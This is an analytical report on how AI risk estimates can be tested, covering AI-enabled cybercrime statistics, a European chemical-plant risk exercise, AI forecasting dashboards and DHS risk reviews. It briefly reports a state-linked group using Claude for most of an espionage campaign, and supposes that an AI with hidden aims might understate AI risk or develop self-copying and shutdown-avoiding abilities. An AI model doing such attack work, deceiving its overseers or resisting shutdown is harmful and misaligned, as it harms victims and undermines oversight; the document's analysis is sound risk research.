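AI developers' threat reports contain the most detailed cases. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in November 2025 that a state-linked group had used the model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* puts the number of targets at about 30. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's account, according to which the group had Claude search databases, extract data and sort it by intelligence value. Such reports show what one attacker did but not how common such misuse is, because a developer sees only the misuse of its own models and decides what to publish. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented, but nobody intended it, and SaferAI's models cover deliberate attacks by people.

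Rodriguez, Popa and others at Google DeepMind (2025) drew on a much larger collection of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. As Murray and colleagues describe the study, the researchers chose representative types of attack, divided them into stages and asked experts which stages were bottlenecks, defined as taking at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those stages. In an invented example, an attack takes 100 hours, including 40 to find a software flaw and five to write an email. Halving the search time saves 20 hours, which lets the attacker make 25% more attacks in the same time, while halving the writing time saves only two and a half hours.

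These records are good evidence of what attackers try to do with AI, but they can't independently confirm SaferAI's choice of scenarios, because Murray and colleagues started from the DeepMind study's list of attack types. A count of attempts also doesn't show how many succeeded or how much damage they did.

The longest-running official series on damage is the FBI's count of complaints from the public. Reported losses rose 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion. According to PPC Land, the FBI separated out AI for the first time that year and found 22,364 complaints that mentioned it, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of the total. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, and there were no such losses in 2024, the remaining losses still rose by about 20%.

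Most of the FBI's total has little to do with hacking. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of it, with investment scams the main cause. Only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios closely resembles these frauds, the one in which an amateur breaks into a company's email and redirects an invoice payment.

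SaferAI compared one of its own figures with recorded data. Its baseline for ransomware against small businesses is $102 million in damage a year, and victims of all kinds paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. An eighth of the total is believable for one type of victim and one method of entry, although damage and ransoms are not quite the same thing. But this comparison checks only the baseline without AI, not the increase the model attributes to AI, which is the disputed part.

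### What the models predicted

The table sets some of the models' results for the best AI of late 2025 beside the closest public records.

| Model result | Closest record | What the record can test |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing damage rises more than any other kind | FBI losses up 26% in 2025 | Direction only, and mostly for other kinds of fraud |
| Many more successful ransomware attacks on small businesses | $813 million in ransoms in 2024, from victims of all sizes | Only the baseline |
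| Less ransomware damage to large companies | Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations up 87% in a year | Very little, since it counts attacks and not damage |
| Less damage from state espionage | Anthropic's account of one campaign | Whether AI mainly gets in such attackers' way |
| Attempts more likely to succeed in seven of nine scenarios | None, because attackers rarely publicise failures | Nothing |

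The espionage result comes closest to a real retrospective check, because SaferAI ran its last simulations in October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. In the model, AI slightly lowered all four factors, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The state-linked group behind the campaign evidently expected the tools to help, since it used AI for most of the work.

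One campaign can't show that average damage from espionage went up. SaferAI's scenario also concerns top-priority operations by the most capable states, and this group may not have been that capable or its campaign that important. Still, the case casts doubt on the reason behind the estimate, and SaferAI had already traced part of the predicted fall to a quirk in how Claude set its ranges. Of the nine results, this one most needs review.

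### How large a rise would be visible

Suppose that recorded losses from one kind of attack average $100 million a year without AI, with a standard deviation of $50 million. In about two years out of three, losses then fall between $50 million and $150 million. If AI raises damage by 20%, the average moves to $120 million, which is well within that range. Losses of $120 million in a single year would be only 8% more probable if AI had caused this increase than if it had had no effect. Even an analyst who knew the old average exactly would need about 49 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

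A doubling is about the smallest rise that a single year's losses would have an even chance of revealing. A tenfold rise would take the average to $1 billion, so one year near $100 million would be strong evidence against it. SaferAI chose a sensible size of error for its test, but the test also needs a record of the right losses. A tenfold rise from the $102 million baseline for small-business ransomware would add about $0.9 billion a year. That would more than double an annual total the size of the 2024 ransom total. In the FBI's total, it would be about a fifth of the 2025 increase, and nobody could distinguish it from the rest.

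Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that gradual increases caused by AI can't be detected directly in such data. Yet a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, an amount that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic in their safety policies. AI could therefore cause damage on that scale without visibly changing the total.

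### Why the records are hard to interpret

Changes in reporting can look like changes in crime. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said that its complaints represented 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016. If that share rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would rise by 20% with no additional crime. Espionage is even harder to count because victims may not know it happened. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the Volt Typhoon campaign, in which state-sponsored intruders went undetected in some networks for up to five years.

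Independent estimates would help, but some that look independent rely on the same data. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (beSpacific, 2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that losses reached $148.2 billion in 2025, up 25.8%. The FBI's total rose by the same percentage. The federation's total and its $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. The federation started from FBI data and evidently multiplied it by a constant factor, so its estimate can't confirm that the rise was real.

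Estimates that use different methods differ widely. The research organisation RAND published three models in 2018 whose totals ranged from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion a year. Two of them estimated how much attacks could destroy without considering how likely the attacks were, and one of those treated every asset as exposed, including cornfields. Estimates for a single attack also differ. Lukosiute and colleagues mention a high-end figure of $10 billion for the 2017 WannaCry worm, while GovAI's report on worms, which shares two of their three authors, gives a figure of about $1 billion.

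The $500 billion total depends heavily on judgment. For losses to organisations, Lukosiute and colleagues start from a British government survey in which 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. This comes to about $726 per business surveyed. Scaling this to the British economy and then to the world gives about $60 billion if each victim's worst incident was its only costly one. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on a typical affected business had been as bad, the figure would be about $1.2 trillion. The researchers assumed that total costs were three times those of the worst incident, which gives roughly $200 billion.

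Even with perfect loss figures, someone would have to decide which losses AI caused. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in a year. If a group that already makes ten attacks a year starts using a chatbot, such a count can rise by ten even though the group makes no more attacks than before. Jackson and colleagues find the opposite problem in databases of software flaws, which typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it.

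The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has probably contributed to the growth of attacks that work by deceiving people. The volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 93%, and ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87%, but the report describes AI's contribution to such trends as secondary to other factors. If a model had predicted that AI would nearly double either figure, the increase would therefore not confirm the model, even though the numbers match.

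Defenders also use AI, but SaferAI's models hold defence fixed. If attackers became ten times as effective while better defences stopped 90% of the attacks that used to succeed, losses would not change. A model that was right about the attackers would still overestimate losses tenfold. Some of the harm might also take the form of security spending, which loss figures omit. Lukosiute and colleagues expect protection to be uneven, because large companies and rich countries buy most of it. Total losses could therefore stay flat while losses among hospitals and small businesses rise.

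The comparison gets harder over time because attackers who don't use AI are becoming difficult to find. SaferAI took its baseline mostly from data collected before attackers widely used AI, and that data becomes less relevant each year as ransom sizes and criminal methods change. Jackson and colleagues suggest that trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to estimate uplift. But such trials can't measure how many criminals would attempt a real attack.

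Lukosiute and colleagues propose watching narrower signs instead: AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. A standing panel would weigh these signs for each type of crime and estimate whether AI's effect had passed a set level, such as a 20% increase in damage. The signs would mostly measure how widely criminals use AI, which would help with SaferAI's test because flat losses would be much stronger evidence against a model once most attackers were known to use AI. But the panel's estimate of damage would still be a judgment, so it could not serve as an independent record.

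### From ordinary losses to a catastrophe

A model might pass every available check on ordinary attacks and still be badly wrong about a catastrophe. The two sets of figures below are invented, and they match for attacks that happen often enough to be counted.

| Damage per attack | Attacks per year, slow decline | Attacks per year, fast decline |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 100 | 100 |
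| $100 million or more | 10 | 10 |
| $1 billion or more | 1 | 0.1 |
| $10 billion or more | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| $100 billion or more | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

A $100 billion attack happens once a century with the slow decline and once in 100 million years with the fast decline. An analyst might be unable to choose between the two, however much data they had on attacks costing less than $1 billion.

Large past attacks narrow the choice of curve somewhat. GovAI estimates that the NotPetya worm did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, which would be very unlikely if such attacks came once in 10,000 years. But a curve that declines slowly up to $10 billion and then drops steeply would also fit everything on record. The curve may also be changing over time. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

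GovAI treats two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, much as a reactor analyst treats near misses. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. GovAI estimates that worst-case versions, needing only modest changes to the code, could have done about $100 billion of damage each. These estimates are better evidence about extreme losses than a curve fitted to everyday ransomware, because they start from attacks that spread around the world. However, they are still ten to a hundred times larger than the recorded damage, and that increase comes from a model.

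Ordinary and extreme attacks also have different causes. A ransomware gang wants its victims to stay in business long enough to pay, while a worm that wipes data at random earns its makers little. A model could predict next year's ransoms exactly and still be no help in estimating whether anyone would release such a worm.

A leak gave GovAI some evidence on that step. GovAI thinks the main technical obstacle to creating a destructive worm is getting an "elite exploit", which is code that takes control of widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency had developed such exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. By the end of June, attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. This supports the idea that the exploits were the bottleneck, though it is a single case. It is weaker evidence of what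 amateurs would do with similar help from AI, because states have carried out the recent major attacks. GovAI notes that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder.

GovAI also asked a panel of experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round, to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. Under that assumption, their median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Events in 2026 can test that forecast only if AI reaches that level, and GovAI thought it had not done so when it published the report in July 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but GovAI now calls both dates conservative because of the rapid progress of Anthropic's Mythos models.

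The gap between recorded attacks and a catastrophic one is even wider for the power grid. A July 2026 study listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page considers an attack that blacks out about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Even if SaferAI's two infrastructure models matched every recorded outage, we still wouldn't know whether attackers can take down many facilities at once, or how long operators would need to restore power.

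## Independent estimates of the same risk: a chemical plant and an AI catastrophe

When there are no recorded losses to test a risk model against, analysts can compare it with someone else's estimate of the same risk. Agreement is reassuring if the two estimates were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. In a European experiment, separate teams estimated the risk from the same chemical plant, and the organisers measured how much the estimates differed and traced many of the reasons. Several groups have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but some of the estimates come from AI systems trained on much of the same text, so they may share the same errors.

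### Seven teams and one ammonia store

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, an exercise that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each. All teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. The organisers disguised the plant's identity and invented a dense population nearby, so that differences between the teams' results would show up clearly.

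Each team searched for hazards in its own way, and all of them found the most important ones. They then analysed a common list of 11 accidents. Six teams estimated how many times a year each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted the safety barriers that would have to fail. For some of the accidents, the table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, before and after the organisers set some assumptions for all the teams.

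| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Many of the differences had mundane causes. Teams had assumed different lengths for the same pipe, and some had ignored that a pipe was in use for only part of the year. They had also taken failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database. When all the teams assumed ten metres of pipe and the same hours of use, most of the disagreement about pipes disappeared.

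Shared assumptions helped much less with the truck's loading arm. One team had split this accident into four causes, including a driver moving the truck too early and a badly connected flange. Industry data existed for only one of the four, so the team guessed the rest, and those guesses largely determined its estimate. Without that team's figure, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. For the truck's tank, the spread of estimates grew because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one.

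The teams also interpreted a "catastrophic" rupture of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the steel tank failed but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. Partly for this reason, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill one person in a hundred ranged from 250 to about 4,750 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk, above the failure rates and the physics of how the gas spreads.

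An analyst can't find this kind of uncertainty by looking at one team's work. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' estimates differed by much more than the error ranges each team gave.

### Agreement on rankings

The six teams agreed more about which accidents were most likely than about how likely they were. Under the common assumptions, all six ranked failure of the ship's loading arm first, although their estimates ranged from one failure in 125 years to one in 77,000. This supports Jackson and colleagues' hope that AI risk models might agree on how risks rank even when they disagree on how large the risks are. But the teams agreed less about the middle of the list, where one ranked the rupture of a pressurised tank second and another ranked it ninth.

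The team that counted barriers ranked the accidents in nearly the opposite order. It put an accident at the ship's loading arm among the least likely and the rupture of a truck's tank, which the other six teams had all originally ranked last, among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the team had not considered how strong each barrier was. That is a good reason to prefer the other six teams' ranking, but it also means that those teams agreed partly because they used the same kind of method.

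Estimates can agree exactly because they use the same data. With the common assumptions, three teams estimated that the plant's feed pipe would leak badly 0.9 times in a million years, and a fourth estimated once. Each team had multiplied ten metres of pipe by a standard rate of about one failure per ten million metres per year. If that rate is wrong for this pipe, all four estimates are wrong by about the same factor, so together they are hardly better evidence than one.

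Widely different estimates can sometimes lead to the same decision. Under the Dutch criterion that the organisers used, an accident expected once in 100,000 years may kill at most ten people. The teams' estimates for such an accident ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so all of them judged that the plant failed. They might not have agreed if the organisers hadn't exaggerated the local population. The disagreement mattered more for a planner deciding how close to a pressurised tank to allow housing, because one team's results implied a lethal zone of 570 metres and another's implied 3,800.

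### A dashboard of AI forecasts

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI systems estimate the risk of catastrophes. Every week, each language model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with at most one per model family, and publishes the median of their answers.

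The launch figures appear below with the institute's earlier human estimates. All are for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

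For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two estimates, and neither of them is above 7.5%, so both must be at least about 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave fairly similar estimates, and Opus 5 gave a much lower one.

The institute's main argument for trusting the models is AI systems' record on short-run questions, which doesn't test forecasts for 2050.

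### Whether the estimates are of the same risk

The models and the expert panel estimated the probability of almost the same event. AIRO defines it as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel's definition would exclude a disaster that unfolded over decades, but this seems unlikely to explain why the panel's 2050 estimate is a third of AIRO's.

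Different expectations about AI progress could explain more of the gap. The panel's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would therefore move most of the way from the panel's 2% to AIRO's 6%. The models also produced their estimates three months later, with access to information about newer systems. Their estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when AI capability in March 2027 was assumed to be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

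Other surveys use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, from inequality to weapons. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. But the threshold for a catastrophic outcome was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the panel's 0.3% for 2030 is the chance of more than 800 million deaths. Even the institute's own panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Comparing these figures without reading the definitions would repeat the ammonia teams' mistake over the refrigerated tank.

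### What agreement among models is worth

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average out to zero), and the errors of any two have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. The sum of the n errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², because it contains n separate errors and n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so:

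variance of the average = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If the errors are independent, r is zero and averaging four forecasts cuts the variance to a quarter. If r is 0.6, the share of the variance that remains is 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 70%, so the four forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the remaining share can't fall below r, which is 60% here.

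| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 4 forecasters | Variance left with 241 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 90% |

Correlated errors also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. A shared error moves all the estimates together, so the spread between them reflects only the part of the error that differs, which has a variance of (1 − r)σ². With four forecasters and r = 0.6, someone who assumed independence and used the spread to estimate the average's typical error would underestimate it by a factor of about 2.6. AIRO uses a median instead of an average, which limits the influence of one odd answer but doesn't reduce an error that all four models share.

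Nobody can measure r for forecasts of catastrophe, since that would take many known outcomes, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. The four launch models come from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. They were probably trained on much of the same text, and all of them can search the web, where the institute's surveys are easy to find. AIRO's figures of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are also close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% given by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The models may have reached their figures by their own reasoning, or they may have slightly adjusted the published ones.

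AI systems have relied on other people's estimates before. Good Judgment points to the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Opus 5's low estimate shows that AIRO's models don't simply repeat one figure, but two models that weigh the same polls differently are still not independent.

The best evidence of shared influence comes from a much larger group of models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The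 models couldn't look up the survey because they had no web access, but 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and could suggest a consensus that people have not reached.

The standard deviation was 23 percentage points among the researchers and 4.6 among the models. If a typical model's error were as large as 23 points, the narrow spread would imply a correlation of 1 − (4.6/23)², or 0.96, between the models' errors, and all 241 models would provide barely more information than one. The models might instead be much more accurate than the researchers, and we can't tell which is true from the spread alone. The standard deviation also fell from 5.5 points among the older half of the models to 3.4 among the newer half. Better judgment or more overlap in training data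 could have caused this.

The institute could help separate these explanations by running AIRO twice, once normally and once with every page of published risk estimates blocked. A large change would show that the models depend on those pages. No change would be harder to interpret, because the models may have learned the estimates in training. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from the training data, which would be a cleaner test, but only a developer could run it.

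### AI systems as judges of AI

Asking AI systems how dangerous AI is may seem circular. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to give a low estimate, so the institute might be least able to trust its answer when the risk was highest. A developer could also unintentionally influence the answer in training, for instance by rewarding a measured tone on controversial subjects.

One reply is that people who estimate this risk have interests too, since many AI experts work in the industry or have built careers on warning about the risk. The figures also don't seem skewed to reassure people. AIRO's estimate for 2050 is three times the human panel's, and in 88% of answers Kauk's models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of disaster. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates than cheaper ones. But an estimate above the panel's could still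 be biased downward if an unbiased one would have been even higher.

The models and the expert panel disagree almost entirely about AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, AIRO gives 8.5% and the panel 4.2%. Subtracting the AI estimates leaves about 2.5% for all other causes in AIRO and 2.2% in the panel. This comparison is rough because medians don't subtract exactly, but the models evidently don't give high estimates for every danger. They might have either special knowledge of AI or a special bias about it.

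The evidence that language models have special knowledge of the risk from AI is thin so far. Kauk cites experiments in which models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly and describe tendencies they had acquired in training. A model with such self-knowledge might estimate the risk better than an outsider could. However, Kauk also cites research that describes this self-knowledge as unreliable, and much of the risk depends on what governments, companies and future systems do.

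The models' good record on short-run questions doesn't rule out bias either, since a model could forecast elections and share prices without bias and still be biased about AI catastrophe. The simplest safeguard is to keep a human panel answering the same questions, as the institute does, and to investigate when its answers diverge from the models'. This works better if the panel answers before it sees the dashboard, since experts who consult AIRO first would add little independent evidence.

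### What disagreement can reveal

Two teams can reach similar estimates from very different assumptions. Before the ASSURANCE organisers fixed any assumptions, two teams' estimates for the feed pipe differed by only about a factor of two. One team had counted ten metres of pipe and thought damage from outside was the main danger. The other had counted 966 metres and used a standard failure rate per metre. The organisers found this out when wider disagreement among the teams led them to compare everyone's assumptions.

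The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with AI risk over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Its adversarial collaboration brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI to search for questions that might change people's minds. Neither group was a random sample. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

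The two sides hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Each side could summarise the other's case accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well.

Both sides thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant 88%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they disagreed about what would follow, including how soon AI would be far beyond human ability in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society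 would respond. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

The two groups disagree much less about a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They agree more partly because this question covers milder outcomes than the one about 2100. But the answers also suggest that many sceptics expect serious trouble from AI eventually and doubt mainly that it will come this century.

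The two groups' estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, even though both gave about 90% for powerful AI and 30% to 40% for a bad outcome within a thousand years. Comparing the groups on only one of those shared estimates would hide the disagreement. The four points of dispute also help identify what to study. For example, faster progress on ordinary AI benchmarks is unlikely to settle the argument, and the participants did not find such progress or AI's near-term economic effects very informative.

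One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, and a no would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without these abilities appearing. Yet on average the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median participants. The two groups also mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

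*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic search. Experts arrange informative questions into a simplified network of conditional probabilities, which can show which early events would change an estimate, and by how much. But finding the source of the disagreement about AI has done little to reduce it, because no one can yet look up how often advanced AI systems will develop dangerous goals. The ammonia teams could settle the length of a pipe as soon as someone pointed out that they disagreed about it.

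## How untested probabilities gain authority

Officials often have to act before anyone can settle such disagreements, and the probabilities they use influence their decisions whether or not anyone has tested them. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced two sets of untested probabilities, one for bioterrorism and one for accidents at a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. Committees of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed both and concluded that neither was a sound basis for decisions.

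### Fixed probabilities for attackers' choices

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide defence spending. DHS finished the first assessment in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee that reviewed the assessment, explains how it worked. It used an event tree, as the 1975 reactor study had. Experts on biological weapons estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target, choose a particular pathogen from a list of 28, and obtain it. Computer models then estimated how many people would die, and DHS ranked the pathogens by the results.

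The reviewers mainly objected that terrorists, unlike failing pumps, choose how to attack. Parnell and colleagues argue that before 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This example proves less than they suggest, because any one combination of target and weapon is improbable beforehand, and a model that gives a small probability to each of a thousand combinations can still get the total probability of an attack right.

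The objection is much stronger when attackers can respond to defences. In an invented example, pathogen A would kill 10,000 people and pathogen B would kill 8,000. Experts think attackers would choose A 70% of the time, so an attack kills 9,400 people on average. A new vaccine then cuts A's toll to 1,000. If the model keeps the 70% fixed, the average toll drops by two thirds, to 3,100. But attackers who know about the vaccine and want the most deaths will switch to B and kill 8,000, so the vaccine cuts the toll by only 15%. This kind of error can change which safeguard looks best, as well as the estimated risk. The committee therefore wanted the model to calculate attackers' choices instead of taking them as an input.

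DHS (2008) disputed a draft of the review. It said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had agreed this was possible. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists would know which choice would kill the most people, when even the US government can't always predict that. The second objection is fair, because attackers in the example who misjudged the two pathogens might still choose A. But a probability that analysts gave before the vaccine existed can't show how attackers will react to the vaccine.

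The two sides also disagreed about facts. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, while DHS admitted one mistake and said it had no effect. The reviewers complained that the epidemic models needed more data than anyone had for any of the pathogens, and so gave an illusion of precision. DHS replied that only six of the 28 pathogens had needed such models, and that the committee had examined a version planned for 2008. The original assessment was secret and DHS declassified only parts of it, so few outsiders could check who was right.

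DHS had also scaled the pathogens' risks to add up to 100. A pathogen with a score of 20 accounted for a fifth of the total risk, but readers couldn't tell whether that total was ten deaths a year or ten thousand. DHS said this suited the officials who had ordered the work, because they wanted to know which pathogens to deal with first. But it also meant that readers couldn't use the results to compare the risk of bioterrorism with that of other threats, a complaint the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made about DHS's risk assessments.

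The committee called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report, but in the draft of its final report it advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS publicly promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable," which let the department decide which ones qualified. The nuclear regulator had withdrawn its support for the reactor study's overall risk estimate after a similar review, but DHS published its next assessment in 2008, still with relative scores. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in it would have altered the committee's findings.

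### Two estimates for one laboratory

Congress gave the reviewers of the Kansas laboratory more power by barring DHS from committing construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the risk assessment. When the first review was critical, Congress ordered a new assessment and a second review on the same terms. The greatest concern was foot-and-mouth disease, which could devastate American livestock farming. The figures below come from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), except for the first annual figure, which is calculated from the 70%.

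| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Outbreak after a release by either of the two riskiest routes | Accidental release through any of 142 events |
| Chance over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Likeliest causes | Contaminated objects, workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The annual risk fell by a factor of about 1,100, and the real change was even larger, because the first figure was for an outbreak and the second was for a release. An outbreak can't happen without a release, and the 142 events should cover more routes than the original two, so the second figure should have been higher than the first if the laboratory hadn't changed.

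The laboratory had changed somewhat. Its designers had finished 65% of their work by the second assessment, and the reviewers thought the plans looked sound. But they also blamed the drop on questionable assumptions. On at least one route, the assessors assumed, with little justification, that staff would make mistakes several times less often than similar workers elsewhere. They also treated all events as independent, and their uncertainty estimates covered random variation but not uncertainty from missing knowledge.

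The assessors described their inputs as conservative, but the reviewers found many of them optimistic and warned that such errors multiply. Three inputs that are each ten times too low make the result a thousand times too low, which would account for nearly all of the difference between the two assessments. The reviewers couldn't establish how large the error was, partly because the documents contained conflicting values.

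The assessment estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely as operating accidents to release the virus, which implies that everything the staff might do wrong would cause roughly one release in a million years. The National Research Council found that the assessment had overstated the earthquake hazard, perhaps twentyfold, by using the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building. Correcting only that mistake would have lowered a total that the reviewers already found implausibly small for a complex modern facility.

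An earlier committee had found the 2010 assessment inadequate too, so none of this makes the 70% right. Very few comparable laboratories exist, so experience could hardly test either figure. KCUR, a local radio station, reported that members of the second committee called the new assessment "not trustworthy." Their chair added that whether to build the laboratory was a policy decision. Kansas's senators and governor urged construction the same day, according to Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012). The review didn't contradict them, because flaws in a risk estimate don't show that the laboratory itself would be unsafe.

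### A personal estimate in the news

The DHS figures came from long technical documents that reviewers could examine in detail. In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The passage, quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), gives a judgmental probability with no calculation. Hubinger presumably sees evidence about new models that most forecasters don't, which makes the opinion worth hearing, but readers can't tell how much of the estimate comes from that evidence. "More than 10%" is also consistent with both 11% and 90%.

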